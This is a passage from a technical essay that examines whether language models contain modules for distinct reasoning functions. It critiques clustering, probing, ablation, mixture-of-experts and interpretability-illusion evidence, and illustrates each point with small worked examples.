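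The method looks for the division that maximises a product:

*L* = *ξ* × *B*

Here *ξ* is the average activity over all pairs of a neuron and a prompt that share a module. The balance score *B* is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, where a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of prompts. Because *B* is a harmonic mean, one tiny module lowers it a great deal.

Take four neurons and four prompts. Two neurons have an activity of 2 on two arithmetic prompts and 0 on two translation prompts, and the other two neurons do the reverse. The obvious division puts each pair of neurons with its own prompts:

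| Division | *ξ* | *B* | *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two modules, each with two neurons and their two prompts | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| One module with an arithmetic neuron and an arithmetic prompt, and one with everything else | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

A real model has far too many possible divisions to check, so Yu and colleagues use a search procedure called IterD (iterative decoupling):

1. Start from a rough division, for example one from an ordinary clustering method.
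2. Keep the prompts where they are, and move each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest *L*.
3. Keep the neurons where they are, and do the same for each prompt.
4. Repeat until nothing moves.

IterD can get stuck at a division that no single move improves, even if a better division exists. More importantly, its rules partly determine the groupings it finds. Two modules cannot share a neuron, and the balance score favours modules of similar size. If a model had a large set of neurons that serve everything and a few small specialised sets, as Han and colleagues' results suggest, IterD would still tend to divide it into *K* modules of similar size.

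### What IterD found in Qwen2.5

Yu and colleagues applied the method to three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. With 10 modules in the largest model, IterD scored 25.2 on *L* (in scaled units), while the best of five standard clustering methods scored 16.9. This is unsurprising, since only IterD is designed to maximise *L*.

A more independent test asks whether the modules carry information about what a prompt is for. The researchers described each prompt by *K* numbers, the average activity of each module's neurons, and trained a simple classifier to sort new prompts into seven categories. These are the percentages it got right for the largest model, using logistic regression:

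| Number of modules | Best standard clustering method | IterD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52.5 | 60.0 |
| 10 | 73.4 | 75.4 |
| 15 | 79.1 | 82.4 |
| 20 | 79.9 | 81.8 |

Guessing would get about 14 percent right, so the modules clearly carry information about the type of task. But the number of modules matters much more than the method used to make them. Yu and colleagues don't compare their modules with random groups of neurons, and the averages of 15 such groups might also separate coding from translation fairly well.

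Human categories also shaped this search. Yu and colleagues drew 1,200 prompts from each of seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. They kept only prompts that belonged to exactly one category, which presumably excluded requests such as explaining a proof in French. Yet prompts that mix functions are the most likely to reveal overlap.

### Kinds of text instead of kinds of reasoning

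To name a module, Yu and colleagues took the prompts on which its neurons were most active and asked a language model what they had in common. The table gives the answers for five modules, with the closest of Ma and colleagues' eight functions:

| What the prompts have in common | Closest function |
|---|---|
| They set a persona or specify a task | None |
| They are short, direct queries | Perhaps knowledge recall |
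| They are not in English | None |
| They ask for creative writing | None |
| They pose programming-competition problems | Several, including logical reasoning and calculation |

None of these is a module for logic, arithmetic or retrieval. With more modules, names such as "Mathematics & Physics" and "Translation & Linguistics" appear. With 20, programming splits into debugging and software, and writing into creative, formal and professional kinds. These finer groups still describe what a text is about or what it's for. "Mathematics & Physics" would include recalling a formula, calculating with it and drawing a conclusion, which the lists of operations treat as separate.

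Yu and colleagues discuss an "information retrieval" module, which has most of its neurons in the first few layers. But in their five-module example, the closest match is "short, direct queries", a group that prompt length alone could explain. The method averages activity over a prompt's tokens, so the opening tokens make up a larger share of the average in a short prompt. Early-layer neurons that respond to the start of any text would therefore look especially active on short queries. Comparing short and long requests for the same fact would show whether the module depends on retrieval or on length.

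Another weakness of the names is that a language model asked what a list of prompts has in common will nearly always offer an answer, even if the prompts are poorly grouped. Yu and colleagues also did not ablate the modules, so it's unclear whether the models need each module for the function it is named after.

Finally, the experiment was very unlikely to find operations, because it averaged over whole prompts. In the subscription problem, finding $80 in the question and subtracting $36 from it happen at different tokens, but the average would combine them. A fairer test would run IterD on the 3,402 separate steps in the CogQA dataset, with the labels hidden. If calculation steps about shopping fell into the same module as those about geometry, that would be much better evidence of a function than finding a module for mathematical text.

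### Features, connections and roles

Features from sparse autoencoders can be clustered as well as neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which helps with neurons that respond to several unrelated things. According to Yu and colleagues, *Scaling Monosemanticity* found that such features form clusters that match their meanings. These clusters again group features by content. Two features can have similar directions because they concern similar things, even if the model uses them in different operations.

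Another option is to ignore activity and look at the connections, which comes closest to Simon's idea of near-decomposability. A common measure, also called modularity, compares the strength of connections inside the groups with what one would expect if the same units were connected at random:

*Q* = sum over groups of [share of connection strength inside the group − (group's share of all connection ends)²]

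Suppose a network has two groups of neurons, with total connection strengths of 4 inside each group and 2 between them. Each group contains 0.4 of the strength and half of the connection ends, so *Q* = 2 × (0.4 − 0.25) = 0.3. If the strength were 2.5 inside each group and 5 between them, *Q* would be zero. *Q* is harder to measure in a transformer because any component can affect any later one through the residual stream. One would have to estimate how much each component's output affects each later component's input.

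Clustering connections would also miss any division of labour that uses the same connections for different roles. In 2021, Róbert Csordás and colleagues were among those who asked when different behaviours develop inside a network that nobody has divided. In *One Model, Two Roles*, Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026) studied an extreme case by training small transformers on hard Sudoku puzzles and mazes. A single set of weights updated two running states in turn, and the only built-in difference was that the puzzle was added in just one of the two kinds of update.

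The two states took on different roles. When Shen and colleagues decoded one of them, they always got a complete candidate solution, even if it was wrong. The other left some squares undecided, and the set of undecided squares changed as the model worked. This difference nearly vanished when both updates received the puzzle. Models with unequal input solved about 59 percent of the Sudokus, compared with 51.5 percent for models with equal input. A design with separate weights for the two updates solved 55 percent, so splitting the weights was not necessary for good performance here.

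These small networks only solve puzzles, and a language model doesn't normally alternate between two states. Still, they show that one set of weights can perform two functions, which could differ in when the weights are used and on what input.

The layer where specialisation appears can also depend on the training objective. In *Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers*, Liu (2025) trained six-layer models on sequences from an artificial grammar. Some models predicted the next symbol, and others filled in missing symbols using the text on both sides. Liu scored each layer by how much its attention varied with the grammatical role of the symbols. On the hardest test, the score was highest in the first layer for next-symbol models and in the last layer for fill-in models, at 0.51 for both. Liu suggests that this specialisation may be necessary for generalising,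 but the evidence is only correlational. A map of functions by depth may therefore not carry over to a model trained with a different objective.

### What ready-made experts divide by

Mixture-of-experts language models are built with separate parts. Each layer contains many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. This design is mainly meant to save computation, since most of the weights are unused for any one token. Designers usually don't assign specialities to the experts, so the specialities that emerge are a natural test of the psychologists' lists. Because the router chooses separately for each token, it could in principle send the copying of "$80" and the subtraction to different experts.

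*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) gives a short description of the text that activates each expert in ERNIE-4.5, a model with 21 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any token. These are four of the experts in layer 4:

| Expert | What activates it |
|---|---|
| 2 | Delimiters and number separators in code, mathematics and metadata |
| 4 | Parts of words in chemical, geological and alphanumeric identifiers |
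| 6 | Names of software components with common endings such as "View" or "Table" |
| 13 | The middles and ends of proper nouns, especially foreign names and places |

The descriptions of ten of the first 15 experts in that layer mention word fragments. Most of the others respond to punctuation, code keywords or common endings. Chemistry and programming also come up repeatedly, but subject matter is mixed with the form of the token. None of the 15 descriptions mentions retrieving, calculating or inferring.

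Layer 4 is an early layer, where a model is still assembling words from their pieces, so later experts might divide the work differently. The descriptions also concern an expert's input, so they would be much the same whether an expert that receives digits adds them, compares them or merely recognises them as a date. To find experts for operations, one would have to keep the tokens fixed and change the task, as Kisako and colleagues did for circuits when they had a model either calculate "2 * 1 + 3" or spell it out. If the router then sent the same symbols to different experts, the tokens themselves could not explain the difference.

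### Building the division in

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, instead trained a model to divide its processing among categories chosen by people. Their model, MiCRo, starts from a pretrained model and makes four copies of every layer, including attention. The copies become experts for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. A router sends each token to one expert at every layer.

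The team based its four categories on brain networks. Han and colleagues also started from neuroscience, but their list includes intuitive physics where the team's has world knowledge, modelled on the brain's default mode network. The logic expert's training data includes physics problems, while the world expert's includes a dataset about everyday physical situations.

Training has three stages:

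1. The researchers collected 3,055 examples from 19 datasets and had GPT-4o assign each sentence of the worked answers to one of the four experts. Each expert then learned from the tokens with its label.
2. They froze everything except the routers, which learned from the same examples where to send each token.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary instruction examples, without expert labels.

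The division largely survived the third stage, even though that stage was by far the longest. EPFL, the Swiss university where most of the team works, gives an example in its news story on the model. Emma wants to split a 60-franc bill among three friends, but knows that one has lost his job and is too proud to say so. The model routes the numbers to the logic expert and the words about the friend's situation to the social expert.

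Ablation shows that the experts matter for different tasks. In models built from Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, removing the logic expert greatly reduced scores on GSM8K and MATH, while removing the social expert slightly improved them. Removing the language expert lowered scores on every benchmark. On BBH, a mixed set of difficult tasks, some subtasks depended on several experts. The localizer for the Multiple Demand network also identified the logic expert. The Theory of Mind localizer was less successful at identifying the social expert, possibly because it had only 10 pairs of stories.

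### Does the division help?

To test what the specialisation contributes, AlKhamissi and colleagues trained two comparison models on the same data. One had the same four copies of every layer but no labels to specialise them, and the other was an ordinary undivided model. MiCRo matched or exceeded both on four reasoning benchmarks. The benefit was clearer with the 1-billion-parameter base model than with the 3-billion-parameter one, where results differed significantly on only some benchmarks.

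Scores rose further when the researchers removed the least relevant expert. But for MMLU and BBH, they reported the best result from removing one expert or none. Picking the best result requires knowing the answers, so the reported gain is larger than a user without them could expect. The first version of *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* reported that the model outperformed comparable ones on seven benchmarks, while the later claim is only that it matches or exceeds them. The researchers have not tested the design on a base model with more than 3 billion parameters.

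This does not imply that ordinary models divide themselves in the same way. MiCRo was trained with labels that marked sentences as logical or social before it could form its own groups. The groups survived later training, which shows that they were compatible with learning, but a model without the labels might never have found them. AlKhamissi told EPFL that current language models do not show such a clear division of labour.

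In all five versions of MiCRo, tokens went mainly to the language expert in early layers and to the other experts in later ones. Han and colleagues reported something similar in ordinary models, where only language neurons were common in the early layers. MiCRo's labels assigned sentences to experts but didn't specify layers, so this order arose without instruction and is better evidence of how transformers organise themselves than the four categories are.

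Good performance doesn't show that the brain's categories are special either. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that their method would work with any meaningful division, such as technical fields or natural languages. In the first version, they compared MiCRo with a model whose experts received random assignments and so became general-purpose. This tests whether consistent labels help, but not whether these particular labels do. A stricter comparison would assign the four experts to law, medicine, programming and cooking, with the same amount of training. If that model reasoned as well as MiCRo, the benefit would come from having any consistent division.

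## Do the categories come from the model or from the analyst?

Three studies that found separate parts in language models disagree about whether logic belongs with arithmetic. Han and colleagues grouped logic with arithmetic and code because these tasks share important neurons. Kean and Boix-Adsera found a subspace that mattered for logic but not for multiplication. Ma and colleagues ranked attention heads by their importance for each of eight functions, and the rankings for logical reasoning, inference and decision-making were similar. The ranking for calculation differed from these three in Llama and Qwen but was close to them in Yi.

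All three papers draw loose comparisons between their results and the human brain. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to brain networks mostly from general knowledge of each network, and they acknowledge that many of the 46 tasks have not been tested directly against brain responses. Ma and colleagues rely on the idea that related functions occupy overlapping brain regions, which would fit almost any result in which similar functions cluster.

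Perhaps each team found the categories it had put in. Or the structure may be nested, with arithmetic and logic as separate parts of a larger system for formal reasoning, and each method may detect only one level. Han and colleagues' clustering algorithm builds a tree by merging the most similar groups, and they cut the tree where it had four branches. A lower cut would give more groups, each smaller, and might separate arithmetic from logic, as Kean and Boix-Adsera's result suggests.

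Ma and colleagues' results are harder to fit into the same tree. Many of their inference steps presumably concern everyday situations, which Han and colleagues would count as physical or social reasoning. A tree has to group logic first with either arithmetic or everyday inference, and the neurons and heads suggest different choices. Both groupings could be right if reasoning is divided differently among heads than among neurons, but Ma and colleagues' only evidence for their grouping is a plot with one dot for each of the eight functions.

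### What a probe can find

A probe can output only the labels its trainer supplies. A probe trained on eight labels would sort every step into those eight kinds, even if the model had five natural kinds of step, or twelve.

High accuracy can also come from the probe's own learning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to name a word's part of speech from the activations of an older language model, ELMo. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45. Grammar is no help with random labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The gap between its accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones is its selectivity:

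| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe learned nonsense labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Ma and colleagues' probe has hidden layers too, so a similar control would help in judging its 75 to 85 percent accuracy.

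Random labels are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" always has the same label in the control task, although it can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. The best strategy is then to memorise each word's label, and the task looks little like language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.48 percent on random labels, which made it look the least selective of those compared, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing that helps a probe learn random labels. Activations that identify the word, for example, make its random label easier to learn.

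The questions in Ma and colleagues' CogQA dataset progress from extracting information to more complex reasoning, so a step's position is a clue to its label, and a control would have to account for that. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning will succeed, and states from early in the chain succeed more often. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe that uses only position should do equally well on the real and shuffled labels. All 50 probes scored higher with the real labels, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

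Passing such a test would show that the activations distinguish Ma and colleagues' eight functions, but not that these are the best eight. A list that divided the same steps by subject matter would probably pass too.

### Arithmetic or digits?

Tasks of one kind often share a format and a type of answer. The following grid separates the operation from the answer:

| | The answer is a digit | The answer is yes or no |
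|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | What is 17 − 9? | Is 17 − 9 equal to 8? |
| Logic | The key is in box 1 or box 2. It is not in box 1. Which box is it in? | The key is in box 1 or box 2. It is not in box 1. Is it in box 2? |

Suppose one model organises its neurons mainly by operation and another mainly by type of answer. These are invented figures for the percentage of top neurons that two tasks share:

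| The two tasks have | Model organised by operation | Model organised by answer |
|---|---|---|
| The same operation and type of answer | 30 | 30 |
| Only the same operation | 25 | 10 |
| Only the same type of answer | 10 | 25 |
| Neither | 5 | 5 |

An experimenter who tests arithmetic only with digits and logic only with yes-or-no questions will see the first and last rows. The two models look identical in those rows, where both seem to separate arithmetic from logic, and they differ only in the middle rows.

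In Han and colleagues' experiment, the arithmetic answers are numbers, while the logic answers are "yes", "no" or whole statements. Logic and arithmetic still ended up in the same group, so answer type is unlikely to explain the grouping. Answer type is a bigger concern in Kean and Boix-Adsera's experiment, where the models wrote out the product in the multiplication task but answered the logic task with the labels 1 and 2. The models could still use those labels for factual questions after the middle-layer subspace was removed, so the subspace did not simply control the labels. But it might be used to judge whether something is correct. A good test would be to state "4 × 9 = 36" and ask for 1 if this is right and 2 if it is wrong. If removing the subspace also damaged these answers, Kean and Boix-Adsera's experiment would have separated judging from calculating, and its conflict with Han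 and colleagues' results would largely disappear.

A task may also not require the function it is named after. In an early version of Kean and Boix-Adsera's multi-step deduction task, every false statement used a category that was missing from the premises. Answering "true" whenever the category appeared in the premises therefore got all 800 questions right without any deduction. Qwen3-8B scored 99.8 percent on that version and 73.6 percent on a later one without the shortcut. Someone using the early version to look for deduction components might instead have found components that check whether a word appears in the prompt.

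### Where to draw the line

Even with well-designed tasks, a cutoff can create groups. Suppose six neurons contribute to two tasks as follows:

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to task A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution to task B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The top two neurons for task A are 1 and 2, and the top two for task B are 5 and 6. A researcher who keeps only these will report two separate sets, although the contributions change gradually from neuron 1 to neuron 6. Keeping the top four for each task gives sets that share neurons 3 and 4.

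The separation that Han and colleagues report also shrinks at wider cutoffs. This could mean that a few specialised groups sit among many shared neurons, or that importance changes gradually, as in the table. Plotting each neuron's importance for arithmetic against its importance for social reasoning would help distinguish these possibilities. Specialised groups should appear as separate clusters, and a gradual spread as a continuous band.

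### When an intervention misleads

Changing a model's activity is a better test of a category than reading the activity with a probe, but it can also give misleading results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that changing a subspace can have the expected effect even if the intact model doesn't use that subspace.

Their smallest example has three hidden units. The network copies its input to units 1 and 3 and leaves unit 2 at zero. Its output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so the output always equals the input, which reaches it only through unit 3. Unit 1 is disconnected, because the output doesn't use its value. Unit 2 is dormant, because it could affect the output but never varies.

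An input of 3 gives hidden values of (3, 0, 3), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). An analyst could take the direction along which units 1 and 2 change equally and copy the activity in that direction from the second run into the first. The sum of the two units must rise from 3 to 5 while their difference stays the same, so each unit goes up by 1. The hidden values become (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. Copying the variation in the disconnected unit 1 has activated the dormant unit 2, so the direction only appears to carry the input.

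Testing both necessity and sufficiency wouldn't expose the mistake. If the inputs average zero, ablating this direction turns (3, 0, 3) into (1.5, −1.5, 3), and the output falls to 0. Retaining only this direction gives (1.5, 1.5, 0), and the output is the correct 3. A direction that plays no part in the intact network would therefore count as both necessary and sufficient by the two tests that Kean and Boix-Adsera use.

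Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small, using the task in which Mary and John go to a shop, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to name Mary. They used an optimisation method to find a direction in one feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the order of the names. Patching that direction from a sentence with the names reversed removed 46.7 percent of the model's preference for the right name. Patching the whole layer, which includes the direction, made the preference slightly stronger. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, patching the rest removed only 13.5 percent of the preference.

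Feed-forward layers are especially prone to this illusion because they have many disconnected directions. In this model, 3,072 neurons feed into an output of only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the output. Hase and colleagues found that facts could be edited in layers that did not seem to store them, and the same illusion may explain why. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer. A direction they found there reversed the model's preference, as did patching the whole stream. Kean and Boix-Adsera's subspaces are also in the residual stream, so the illusion is less likely for them but still possible.

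In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) doubt that "illusion" is the right word. They show that even intuitive explanations can meet the technical definition, and they attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. Makelov and colleagues note that the three-unit example depends on the choice of axes, because rotating them can give the illusory direction the role of unit 3. The distinction is less arbitrary in a real model, where such a rotation would have to mix activity from different components.

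Ablation can also lead researchers to underestimate what a component does. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers during factual recall and found that another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might teach a network to cope with missing parts. If one layer adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a backup layer raises its own contribution from 2 to 8 when the first is ablated, the score drops by only 4.

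Backups can create a false category when they serve only some tasks. Suppose arithmetic and logic use the same component, but only arithmetic has a backup for it. Ablating the component would damage logic but not arithmetic, so the component would look specific to logic.

### Double dissociation without modules

A backup for one task explains only half of a double dissociation, but the six neurons in the earlier table can produce both halves. Removing neurons 1 and 2 lowers task A's score by 9 of its 15 points and task B's by only 1, and removing neurons 5 and 6 has the reverse effect. So even a clean double dissociation shows only that components are specialised, not that a boundary separates two modules.

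In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut made this point with a neural network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. The network had no separate parts for concrete and abstract words, but damage to some connections impaired its pronunciation of abstract words more, and damage to others impaired its pronunciation of concrete words more.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording raised a related problem in 2017, when they applied neuroscientists' methods to a simulated microprocessor that ran three video games. Removing certain transistors stopped one game but not the other two. They warned against calling these "Donkey Kong transistors", since a transistor performs a basic operation that only one game may need. Likewise, neurons that matter for a language model's answers about buoyancy may compute something much more general, or much narrower, than physical reasoning.

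Testing more tasks makes this mistake less likely. If removing a transistor stopped ten different platform games and no racing games, a name that mentioned platform games would at least let us predict what happens to an eleventh. Han and colleagues ablated one task's neurons during *other* tasks, so their results are stronger evidence for a domain than damage to the original task would be.

### More than one explanation can fit

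More data and better controls might not lead to a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to get there. A network could work out "at least one" and "not both" and require both to be true, or it could work out "only the first" and "only the second" and require either:

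| Inputs | At least one | Not both | Only the first | Only the second | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues looked for two candidate algorithms for XOR in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in several different sets of neurons. They also searched for circuits first and then interpreted them. Many circuits computed XOR on their own, and each had several valid interpretations.

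XOR has only four possible inputs, so experimenters have few chances to tell explanations apart. A language model can be tested on millions of inputs, but it also has far more parts that could match an explanation. Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. One alternative is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or lets someone control it. By that standard, researchers could use both "formal reasoning" and "logic without arithmetic" if each predicted something the other did not.

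The problem gets worse if the mapping between algorithm and network can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can then be mapped onto any algorithm. A flexible enough mapping can perform the computation itself, much as a large probe can memorise random labels. In practice, most researchers allow only linear mappings, which avoids this result but assumes that models encode features linearly. Without that assumption, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow. Most of the evidence about reasoning functions concerns heads, neurons or linear subspaces, so this result doesn't make it vacuous, but it may miss functions that a model encodes in other ways.

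### How much can the analyst invent?

Despite these objections, some categories are less arbitrary than others. When ablating the neurons for one task lowers accuracy on another task with different wording, the two tasks must share something inside the model, because a label cannot lower accuracy. Kean and Boix-Adsera's subspace likewise worked for nonsense words and for phrasings not used to find it, and it should have failed on these if it had captured only the original vocabulary and wording.

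The results also recur across models. In each of Han and colleagues' six models, ablation did 6 to 12 times as much damage within a domain as across domains. On average, if one ablation did more damage than another in one model, it also did more in a second model about 80 percent of the time. Noise in one model would not produce this consistency, but the format of the questions could, because all six models answered the same ones.

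Han and colleagues tested their four domains against arbitrary groupings by shuffling the domain labels among the tasks 10,000 times. The real labels gave a far larger difference in overlap than would be expected from shuffling. This makes it unlikely that the analysts invented the whole structure, but it doesn't show that their four domains are the best description of it. A list that gave logic its own domain would probably also beat random groupings, and so might one that sorted the tasks by type of answer. Poldrack's worry about phrenology and brain scans applies here too.

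### A contest between lists

Researchers could settle more of this by making rival lists compete on the same model:

1. Collect tasks that vary the operation, the subject, the format and the type of answer independently.
2. Have people assign the tasks to categories under each list before anyone looks inside the model.
3. Ablate the important components for each task and measure the damage to every other task.
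4. Use some of the tasks to estimate how much damage to expect within and between each list's categories.
5. Predict the damage for the remaining tasks, and compare the errors.

Researchers should also compare the lists with random groupings of the same sizes and with groupings by answer type, prompt template and word meaning. If knowing whether the answer is a digit or yes/no predicts damage as well as knowing whether the task is arithmetic or logic, the psychological labels add little.

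Here is how the scoring could work, with invented figures for the percentage points of accuracy lost on four pairs of new tasks. One list puts arithmetic and logic together, another separates them, and a nested list treats them as different parts of one domain:

| Task that supplies the neurons → task tested | Actual loss | Predicted, together | Predicted, separate | Predicted, nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
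| Arithmetic → arithmetic | 30 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Logic → logic | 20 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Arithmetic → logic | 10 | 20 | 6 | 10 |
| Arithmetic → physical | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 200 | 82 | 50 |

The nested list predicts best because ablating the components used for arithmetic damages logic tasks by an amount between the damage to arithmetic tasks and the damage to physical reasoning tasks. A list with more categories can always fit the tasks used to build it more closely, so a fair comparison uses only the errors on new tasks. A list should also predict well across several ablation methods, since backup components or dormant directions may distort the results of any one method.

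None of the three teams that disagree about logic ran this comparison. Han and colleagues came closest, by testing whether sharing a domain predicts neuron overlap after accounting for prompt similarity. But they did not compare their four domains with another list of functions or predict results for held-out tasks.

Their data would allow a first attempt. The 46 tasks give 2,070 ordered pairs, in which the first task determines which neurons are damaged and the model is then tested on the second. The 20 formal tasks could be split into arithmetic, logic, and code and algorithms, to see whether these finer categories predict the damage better than the original ones. The answer would be tentative, because there are only four logic tasks and three of them merely swap "right" for "wrong". A better test would add tasks from both rows and both columns of the grid of keys and sums, and would use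 Qwen3-8B, which Ma and colleagues have studied, as have Kean and Boix-Adsera.
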